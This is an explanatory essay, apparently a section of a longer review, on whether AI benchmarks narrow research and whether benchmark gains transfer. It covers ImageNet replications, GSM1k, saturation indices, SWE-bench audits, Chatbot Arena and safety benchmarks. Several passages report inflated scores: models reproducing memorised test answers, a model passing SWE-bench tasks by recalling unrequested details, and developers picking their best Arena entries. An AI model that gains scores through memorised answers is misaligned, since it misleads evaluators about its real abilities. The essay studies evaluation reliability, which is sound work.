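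People who argue that AI narrows research often cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They studied natural scientists who used AI, in fields such as biology, medicine, chemistry and physics, and left out computer science. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but as a group they covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. The study concerns what happens when other sciences adopt AI, so it does not directly show whether benchmarks have narrowed AI research itself.

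None of the trends shows a cause, because the field changed in many ways at once. Critics of the benchmark explanation point out that computing power and company funding grew over the same years. The timing is also hard to explain by benchmarks alone. Speech researchers had organised their work around shared tests since the late 1980s, yet the concentration that Lu and colleagues measured barely changed until 2017. Benchmarks could still have contributed if their influence grew, or if they helped researchers agree quickly that the transformer was better.

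Lu and colleagues found the same cycle of excitement and exhaustion in structural biology after the arrival of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of photographing frozen molecules. It spread without a leaderboard because it produced good pictures, so a successful method may be enough to make a field converge. They also suspect that peer review plays a part. At the conferences they studied, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Less confident reviewers might rely more on benchmark scores, but none of these studies checked whether they do.

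Benchmarks also don't easily explain why, in Koch and colleagues' data, concentration on datasets rose more slowly in language research than in vision research, since both areas relied heavily on benchmarks. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to build, or that larger communities are better at producing their own. Mathematics and physics, which have few leaderboards, stayed as varied as before in Bekkerman and colleagues' data. That fits the critics' view, but those subjects also had no equivalent of the transformer and far less commercial funding.

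To look for causes, AI researchers could copy the school studies that compared states. They could track the range of methods and topics in task communities that acquired a popular leaderboard and in similar communities that did not. The records that Koch and Ott used contain many of the necessary dates. The hard part would be finding similar communities, since people tend to build leaderboards for problems that are already attracting attention.

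## Whether benchmark gains carry over to other tasks

AI researchers can check a benchmark by giving the same systems a second test, much as education researchers use audit tests to check a state's school tests. AI researchers can also run ten years' worth of models on a new test, as long as someone has kept copies, whereas education researchers can't go back and give a new mathematics test to the fourth-graders of 1992.

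### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had been tuning models on the original pictures for almost ten years, so the models might have become good at those pictures in particular. For the new ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new test had 10,000 pictures in the same 1,000 categories.

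Every model did worse on them. The table counts only a model's first guess, which is a stricter rule than the contest's.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

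Chance cannot explain drops this large, because with 10,000 pictures it rarely moves a score by more than a point. The newest models lost the least. They came after the most tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one, so the whole gain carried over. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. In Kentucky's schools, only about a quarter of the fourth-grade mathematics gain carried over.

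Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models almost recovered their original scores. An absolute score therefore depends heavily on small decisions about which pictures to keep. By the contest's own measure, such decisions lowered the score of the best model of 2018 by about five years' worth of progress.

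Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who accepted each picture's label, which is a noisy estimate when only a few workers judge each picture. If seven workers out of ten accept a label, the picture may be a clear one that scored low by chance or a poor one that scored high by chance. The new pictures came from raw search results, which contain more poor pictures than a finished test set does, so more of them had scored high by chance, and the new test was harder than the matching suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the shares and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

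Kaggle's contests provide a similar check on a larger scale. Like the Netflix prize, they decide the winner on data held back from the public leaderboard. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, the public ranking predicted the final one remarkably well, even in contests with thousands of teams.

Gains had close to the best chance of carrying over in these checks, because each new test copied the old one as closely as possible. A model that had learned to recognise Flickr photographs of terriers would do well on both versions of ImageNet.

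### Different pictures, same ranking

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it while keeping its size. It also has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but none of the categories appears in ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from an enormous web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong.

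Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained them from scratch on ImageNot. They wanted to know whether researchers would have picked the same winners if they had competed on ImageNot instead of ImageNet all along. Because they already knew ImageNet's ranking, they might have kept adjusting the training until the expected design came out on top. To prevent this, they decided in advance how many settings they could try for each design and gave every design the same tuning budget.

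The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the correlation between the two sets of relative scores was 0.99.

The ImageNot result is strong evidence that the winners on ImageNet were not just good at ImageNet, but weaker evidence that the field lost nothing by competing on it. Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had become popular, largely by doing well on ImageNet. A design that would have excelled on ImageNot but scored badly on ImageNet would probably never have become well known enough to be included. ImageNot also matches ImageNet in size, so the result does not show what would have won on a benchmark with little data, where Dotan and Milli think neural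 networks have less of an advantage.

Rankings can also stay stable after they stop being informative. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, such as a picture of a dog in a street full of signs and mailboxes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' answers with corrected labels that allow for more than one answer per picture. ImageNet scores closely tracked scores on the corrected labels among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half. Several models already agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Beyond that point, a model can raise its ImageNet score partly by learning the mistakes and habits of the people who labelled the pictures.

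### Photographs from clinics and farms

ImageNot and the rebuilt ImageNet both consist of pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) used six collections that specialists had assembled for a practical purpose. They took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, trained each one further on every collection, and tuned the settings carefully. The table covers only networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet.

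| Task | Gain on the task for each 10 points gained on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in images of cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage caused by diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land in satellite pictures | 0.0 |

(The gains are in points on each task's own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

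Satellite pictures are an unfair test, because even modest networks already got more than 98% of them right. The eye scans left room for improvement, and Fang and colleagues raised results by about three points on the task's scale just by varying the colours and angles of the training scans. They also trained two networks of different sizes with extra data and larger images, and submitted them to the contest that the scans came from. The smaller one scored slightly higher, and the contest's winner had beaten both with more changes of this sort. Someone who wanted better eye screening would have gained more from work on eye scans than from the latest ImageNet record.

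Among weaker networks, results on other tasks followed ImageNet scores much more closely, so the early progress seems to have carried over widely and the later progress less so. Older research had found consistent gains on a dozen other image collections, all of which also came from the web. ImageNet scores appear to predict performance well on other web pictures but poorly on pictures from a laboratory or clinic, which would reconcile these results with ImageNot. There are exceptions, such as a network much more recent than most of the 19, which did better still on the wildlife photographs.

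Each of the six datasets had fewer than 50,000 training images, which is typical of practical work, and larger datasets might have rewarded better designs more. Even so, the results are good evidence of narrowing within a subject, because after about 2014, work on network design that raised ImageNet scores did little for several practical uses of image classification.

### Fresh arithmetic for language models

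Language models present a harder problem, because a model may have been trained on the test questions. GSM8K is a collection of primary-school maths word problems, and its questions and answers are on the internet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind. They kept the new set, GSM1k, secret so that it could not end up in anyone's training data.

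The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems to the old ones on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They then showed people four old problems and a new one and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

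Accuracy still fell by as much as 8% for some models. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family of the same name did worse on the new problems, as did several little-known models that ranked near the top of a popular public leaderboard. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the test. However, that likelihood explained only about a third of the differences in the size of the drop between models.

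The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Their developers may have chosen training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test. They note that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no drop, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Weaker models also learned skills that carried over to the new problems. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

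The drops were much smaller than the inflation in some state tests, but their pattern differed between benchmarks. On ImageNet nearly every model lost a similar amount, so the ranking stayed largely the same. On GSM8K only some developers' scores were inflated, and the same kind of uneven inflation makes league tables of schools misleading.

Writing new problems is expensive, so some researchers have looked for signs of memorisation without them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks to exam-centred schooling. The researchers had a model garble a question several times by deleting parts and adding irrelevant text, then had the same model answer from several garbled versions at once. This should not help a model that is working out the answer, but many models did better than when they got the full question. Song and colleagues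 infer that the fragments helped the models recall the test. The sample was only 100 questions, and a model might also benefit from several rewordings for reasons unrelated to memory.

### When the best scores bunch together

A benchmark cannot show whether gains carry over once it has stopped registering gains. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often this happens. They collected the top scores on 60 text benchmarks, most of which leading developers had used in their own reports, and gave each benchmark a saturation index from 0 to 1:

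index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is roughly how far apart two equally good models would typically score by luck. If the gap between s₁ and s₅ is small compared with SE, R is small and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7, meaning the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

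The standard error depends on the number of questions, m:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. The choice makes a great difference when, for example, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on 1,000 questions.

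| | Square root of the sample size | Full sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted (m) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error | 7.9 points | 1.4 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| Saturation index | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full sample size, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking from least to most saturated barely changed (correlation 0.92). So the ranking is fairly reliable, but the figure of "29 of 60" mostly reflects how they chose to count questions.

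Neither version of the formula is quite right. All the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the formula usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between two models. But it also leaves out how scores vary with the wording of the instructions and from one run to the next.

Akhtar and colleagues also report that larger benchmarks are less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (55% of those more than five years old, against 43% of those less than two years old), though the trend in the index was not statistically significant. The study found no advantage in keeping the test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions,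 which is too few to tell.

### Mastery or a worn-out test

A benchmark may be saturated because models have mastered it. When the MATH benchmark of competition problems came out in 2021, the best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on 500 of its problems. Some of the questions had leaked into training data, but leaks are unlikely to explain much of a rise that large. Once models have mastered a benchmark, researchers can move on to a harder one.

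The best scores can also bunch far from 100%. LiveBench, whose organisers replace its questions regularly to prevent memorisation, had an index of 0.99, although its best score was about 79%. The models may all have lacked the same skill, or the questions they got wrong may have been faulty. The index cannot distinguish these cases. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as bunching near a benchmark's ceiling, but they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models always count as near it. Ott and colleagues found benchmarks that had stopped producing records, and many of these could have stalled for any of these reasons.

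To find out, someone has to read the questions the best models still get wrong. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had helped select in 2024. Each task is a real problem reported in one of 12 public software projects. A model reads the report and the existing code and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the model has not seen. Developers routinely included their scores in announcements, but the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

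OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers found serious faults in 59% of the 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. In one task, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem report never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs in the program although the report described only one. If all of these faulty tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the whole benchmark, not far above the best models.

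OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI asked models from three companies, including its own, to recall the tasks, and every model reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned an unusual setting from a later version of the software, which the model needed to pass but the task description did not ask for.

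So the faulty tests lowered the models' scores, while memory of the answers raised them. OpenAI did not work out how much of the total score came from memory. It concluded that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the answers. That is plausible for the last few points, where the remaining tasks were often unfair, but it does not apply to most of the rise to 75%. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the test "Flawed" on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of its collection of benchmark results.

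OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated review with human checks found 27% of the tasks broken, while a panel of engineers put the share at 34%. Some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, but around a quarter of the benchmark had other faults, most of which could cause a correct solution to fail. A programmer who failed all the tasks with these other faults would score about 75%. The best models had already scored higher, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

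An independent audit had also found 15% to 24% of the benchmark's tasks unsolvable, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

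These audits cast doubt on the exact scores and on small differences between models. They give no reason to doubt that models got much better at programming, and the revenue from coding agents suggests that customers noticed the improvement. The practical problem is that the tests became unreliable so quickly. OpenAI endorsed SWE-Bench Pro in February and rejected it five months later.

### Picking the winning entry

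Test questions should be harder to memorise if they change every day. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula similar to the one used to rank chess players.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests. They found that the organisers also gave a few large companies an advantage by letting them enter many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best version's rating. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. They found no academic laboratory that did the same. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

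Choosing the best of many entries raises a rating even if all the entries are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so luck could easily explain the difference. With that much uncertainty, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points above its true rating.

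That sort of advantage should fade as voters keep comparing the published model with others. But companies can also enter versions that answer in different styles and keep the one voters like, and this advantage lasts. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which came near the top of the ranking. The version Meta released to the public came far lower when the site later ranked it.

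Large companies also collect more of the questions that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. These data are useful because questions recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. To measure how much the data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from the Arena. They compared each copy with a small Llama model on 500 questions from the site, using another model as the judge, and also tested the copies on MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test.

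| Share of training material from the Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate doubled while the MMLU score stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to the Arena without improving in general. This is one of the few experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models for one leaderboard and then checked them on a different test, as an audit would. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and practice at answering Arena visitors' questions is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry. A better comparison would test whether people also preferred the Arena-trained model in conversations collected elsewhere.

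### Scores that rise together

Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which suggests that training for one test helps at least somewhat with others. Epoch AI compared results across its collection of benchmarks and found that models that do well in one subject usually do well in others, though scores agree somewhat more closely within a subject. A single number for each model accounts for much of the variation in scores. The rest seems to reflect the priorities of particular companies. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better at long computer tasks than their general level would predict, and worse at mathematics and interpreting images.

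This is some of the best evidence that higher scores reflect wider ability. If developers had gamed an AI benchmark heavily without otherwise improving their models, its results should stand out from those of other benchmarks, as the state mathematics test's did in the Texas schools that Klein and colleagues studied.

Scores can also be correlated for other reasons. Suppose each company has separate teams for mathematics and programming, and neither team's work helps the other. A company with more money will have two better teams, so its model will score higher on both kinds of test. Mathematics and programming scores would then be correlated across companies even though no gain had carried over from one to the other. Time has a similar effect, because almost every score rises from year to year. Contamination could also raise many scores at once if one company is careless about its training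 data and another is not.

Benchmark scores can also track performance on other tasks across all models but not among the best ones. Fang and colleagues found a clear overall trend between ImageNet scores and performance on their six practical tasks, but it mostly disappeared when they left out networks that scored below 70%. Almost any benchmark can separate a model from 2020 from one from 2026. Buyers and researchers more often need to choose between two recent models a few points apart, and a high overall correlation is much less useful for that choice.

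Still, it seems unlikely that separate effort on each benchmark explains most of the pattern. The leading models did well on GSM1k, whose questions they could not have seen. Models also improve on benchmarks created after they were trained. The simplest explanation is that training a larger model on more data improves many skills at once. In the two-task model, this is the case where progress on one task helps the other, at least for the skills that benchmarks cover.

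### Safety tests that measure ability

When two benchmarks are meant to measure different things, scores that rise together are a problem. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined each model's results on a range of ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks across models.

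Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. One example was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that knows more facts makes fewer of these mistakes, whether or not anyone has tried to make it honest. Scores on other benchmarks, including some that test for social bias, had little to do with capability. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models rated as less safe because they knew more.

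Ren and colleagues worry that a company could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. They propose that safety researchers focus on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable. Their results lend some support to Lotfi and colleagues' fear about safety scores, and Eriksson and colleagues cite the results in their review of benchmark criticism.

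One reply is that a benchmark can be closely linked to capability and still be valid. A medical system that gives fewer wrong answers is safer for patients, even if it became more accurate only because it got larger. The finding matters more for deciding who deserves credit and where to spend the next research grant than for judging whether the system is safe. Another reply is that such links can change. They were found in models trained up to 2024 with the methods of that time, and a new training method could raise capability while lowering truthfulness. If researchers stopped measuring truthfulness because it had always improved along with capability, they might not notice when it no longer did.

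## How far laboratories resemble schools

The best evidence that tests crowd out other work comes from schools, so its relevance to AI depends on how closely AI research resembles schooling. The table compares American schools under No Child Left Behind with AI research on six features that could make narrowing more or less likely.

| Feature | Schools | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | The state, for every public school | Developers choose from hundreds, though reviewers may expect particular ones |
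| What a low score costs | Penalties for the school and sometimes its staff | Customers and investment for a company, a publication for an academic |
| How long a test lasts | Often many years | Sometimes only months |
| Rival tests | Only the state's test counts | Anyone can publish one |
| Neglected work | The pupil misses it | Another group may do it |
| Other rewards | Few | Sales and citations |

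### Choosing one's own exam

A school had to give the state's test to nearly all its pupils and could not publish a different result instead. An AI company chooses which scores to include in the report that accompanies a new model. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 such reports, published between January 2022 and November 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers, and found 190 different benchmarks in them.

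A company with that much choice has less reason to tailor its research to any one test, which makes narrowing less likely. But the 190 benchmarks may not all measure different things. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for recent models and found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models had in common.

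Coding benchmarks can be similar even when developers choose them freely. *SLR-Eval* (2026) includes a survey of 39 model releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026, which together reported results on 26 public coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands, appeared in 34 releases, while eight of the benchmarks appeared in only one. In 24 of the 26, the model is told what the program should do and scored on whether its code does it. None required the model to judge whether the request was sensible, which is a large part of a software engineer's job. When OpenAI helped select the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, vague task descriptions counted as defects. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes the work of deciding what to build.

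*SLR-Eval* tests that missing part. In its 58 tasks, models must find and fix flaws in real design proposals for software such as Linux, and the best model scored 0.447 out of 1. The paper also cites a study of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who reported the smallest productivity gains from AI in design and planning and the largest in writing and debugging code. These results are consistent with narrowing, but design may simply be harder to automate, whatever companies measure. Models also earn credit only for objections that human reviewers raised, so a score well below 1 does not prove that a model designs badly.

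Freedom to choose also lets companies test some things very lightly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers tested three of them for social bias, each time using the BBQ question set, either alone or with one other measure.

Companies can drop a test as well. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH. Saturation is the obvious reason, but a developer can also omit a score because the test is expensive or the result is unflattering, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found public scores for only 7.6% of the possible combinations of 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Many scores are missing simply because nobody runs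 every old model on every new test. Even so, buyers of AI often cannot compare all the models on the same test, as parents could with the schools in their state.

Academics have less freedom than companies, at least in some fields. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists. All three who worked on language said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art. One participant also described reviewers asking why a paper had not used a larger model, which the university could not afford to run. The two who studied how people use computers and the two who worked on computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Interviews with eight people recruited through one university and personal contacts cannot show how common this is. If the pattern holds, benchmarks are close to compulsory in language research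 but optional in some other areas of computer science.

### The price of a low score

Under No Child Left Behind, a school that comfortably met its targets, as most did by Reback and colleagues' estimate, could stop worrying about them. A leaderboard has no pass mark, and the company in first place can lose its position whenever a rival improves, so companies near the top are always under pressure. This makes narrowing more likely at these companies than it was in a typical school.

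The penalties are milder for companies than for schools. No law requires a laboratory to replace its staff after a bad result, and a company that does poorly on one benchmark can advertise its score on another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the groups that act on scores: customers choosing a model, investors deciding where to put money, journalists and regulators. Each group also sees other information, including a model's price and its public failures.

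Low benchmark scores can have much worse consequences for an individual academic than for a company. A company with a popular product can continue a project through two years of bad scores, but a doctoral student whose papers keep getting rejected may have to leave research. The pressure to narrow is therefore probably strongest among junior researchers in fields where reviewers want record scores.

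### New tests and rival tests

The best score on SWE-bench was 1.96% when the benchmark came out in October 2023. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 95% about thirty months later, though that version leaves out some unfair tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Developers had already moved on to other tests by then. DeepSWE, a benchmark published in 2026, appeared in 18 of the releases that *SLR-Eval* surveyed, and all six developers used it. HumanEval, the standard coding test of 2021, appeared in one.

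Replacing benchmarks quickly gives a team less time to exploit the quirks of one test, so it makes narrowing within a subject less likely. It does little about narrowing between topics if each new benchmark covers the same kind of work as the old one. It may also keep scores inflating quickly. Koretz found that school scores inflate fastest while a test is new, and a field that changes its tests every year could always be in that phase.

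AI researchers who think the existing benchmarks neglect something can publish a rival, whereas teachers can't replace a state test that they think neglects essay writing. *SLR-Eval*, for example, argues that coding benchmarks neglect design and introduces one on which the leading models do poorly. Rival benchmarks make narrowing less likely, but only if other people adopt them.

Researchers often do not use the most suitable dataset. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch explained that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still use the famous one, because a paper needs a widely recognised test to look legitimate. He added that a good dataset can cost millions of dollars to create. Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that when a problem has several benchmarks, researchers can report only the ones on which their own models do well.

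### Missed lessons and neglected topics

The same average shift of effort should do less damage in research than in schools. If a third of the research groups working on a problem abandon it, the others can still solve it, and everyone can read their results. Pupils cannot divide the curriculum among themselves in this way, so if every school in a state cuts its science lessons by a third, every child gets less science.

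Research groups face similar incentives, so they may all stop working on the same skill. Some work also needs the largest models, and if the few companies that build them neglect a skill, universities cannot easily make up for it.

Researchers can also gain more than teachers from work that no benchmark scores. A teacher who keeps up history lessons under testing pressure gains little beyond personal satisfaction. An AI company can sell a feature that no leaderboard measures, and an academic can become well known for opening up a new topic. In the two-task model, these rewards add to m, the return on unscored effort. In the example with competing tasks, the larger reward for the scored task halved unscored effort to 0.33. If m also rises to 1.5, unscored effort rises to 1.0, above its original level.

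One of the language researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed deliberately looked for such openings, saying that "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well." Benchmarks may even push researchers away from the topics they cover. In *On Benchmarks*, Vivalt expects that as benchmarks spread, some social scientists who use AI to turn text into data will move to subjects without benchmarks, because nobody there can show that their measurements are poor. They would also get credit for being first. This would broaden research, although part of the motive would be to escape scrutiny.

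Outside rewards do not cover every useful improvement. Customers pay for what they notice, so a faster coding agent increases sales more reliably than a slightly less biased model. Citations can also reward researchers for following the majority, as they did for the machine-learning researchers who were slow to take up deep learning.

### Why there is no comparison group

The studies of No Child Left Behind were possible because some states had accountability systems years before others. AI research offers no similarly useful comparison. Benchmarks became more important while chips got cheaper and investment grew, and leaderboards tended to appear for problems that were already popular, so a subfield that narrowed after getting a leaderboard might have narrowed anyway.

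Dave and colleagues think such questions are hard to study empirically because they concern what would have happened otherwise, so they built a simulation. Language models play the strategists at AI companies, a regulator and several kinds of investor, while fixed rules govern 51 groups of customers. In one experiment, they hid the benchmarks' questions from the companies, which brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The result depends on assumptions about what benchmarks reward and what customers need, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test, not as a prediction.

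*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) comes closer to the missing kind of study. It estimates how much deep learning changed the number of publications in each field of computer science, and puts the change for machine learning at 5.76%. That seems low for a method that took over the field, but such estimates depend heavily on the comparison used. Researchers could try to estimate a leaderboard's effect in a similar way, by comparing subfields before and after one appears.

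A study that compared research problems with and without leaderboards would face a difficulty that the school studies mostly avoided. Few families move to another state because of its tests, but researchers change topics easily. Suppose 100 groups work on each of two similar problems, one problem gets a leaderboard, and ten groups switch to it. That problem now has 110 groups and the other has 90. The difference is 20 groups, twice the number that the leaderboard actually attracted. Following individual researchers from year to year would avoid this mistake, because the study would count each move once.

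Choosing tasks that run on an ordinary computer would reduce the influence of expensive chips. Researchers could deal with leaderboards that merely follow fashion by using contests whose organisers pick each year's tasks from competing proposals. Problems that narrowly missed selection should have been about as popular as those that narrowly won, so they would make a good comparison group if the organisers kept records.

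A conference could also run an experiment by announcing two otherwise identical tracks, telling reviewers in one to ignore record scores, and randomly assigning willing authors to a track before they start their projects. If the conference changed the reviewers' instructions only after papers arrived, the experiment would show whether scores affect acceptance but not whether they affect what people choose to work on.

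### The end of Papers With Code

One disruption has already happened with the closure of Papers With Code, the website that supplied the data for the dataset counts by Koch, Ott and their colleagues. The site started in 2018 and became part of Facebook, now Meta, in December 2019. According to the online course company Coursera, it had more than 1,500 leaderboards covering over 1,000 tasks. Meta shut it down on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA, a rival that now tracks record scores. The closure apparently came without warning, and Hugging Face almost immediately announced a partnership to continue the work.

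The live rankings stopped, but copies of much of the data survive. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the historical tables and the links between papers and code cannot be fully recovered, and that Hugging Face's version differs in scope. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has since been rebuilding the leaderboards with AI agents that read papers, and he checks the results himself.

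The closure affected every subfield at once, and coding agents transformed the field in the same period, so simply comparing 2024 with 2026 would prove little. A better study would compare communities that had relied on the site's rankings with communities that kept their own leaderboards. If public rankings narrow research, the range of datasets and methods should have widened more in the first group after July 2025.

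A null result would be hard to interpret, though. The closure removed a list of scores, but the benchmarks remained and reviewers could still ask for record scores. Rogge says that the site was no longer maintained after Meta acquired it, so some communities may have stopped using it long before it closed. The closure also removed the source that earlier studies had used to count datasets. Anyone repeating those counts would have to extract dataset use from the papers themselves, for the years both before and after the closure. Otherwise, a change in the counting method could look like a change in research.

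Perspective API, a free Google service that rates how toxic a piece of text is, may give a cleaner test because it closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. It found that the service had become the standard measure of toxicity, and that results shifted when its operators retrained the model without telling users. If a shared measure narrows research, later papers should define toxicity in more varied ways and study kinds of abuse that the service handled badly. Many researchers will probably ask a large language model to do the rating instead, which could replace one standard with another. Hartmann and colleagues have also released the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can compare later measures with the old one.

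## What happened when tests were redesigned or stakes were lowered

Reformers have tried making tests harder to game, adding more measures, changing how much each question counts and lowering the stakes. Governments have made several of these changes in schools, and researchers could compare Wales with England, which kept the old system. AI researchers have proposed similar changes to benchmarks but have rarely checked whether these changes affected what research people did.

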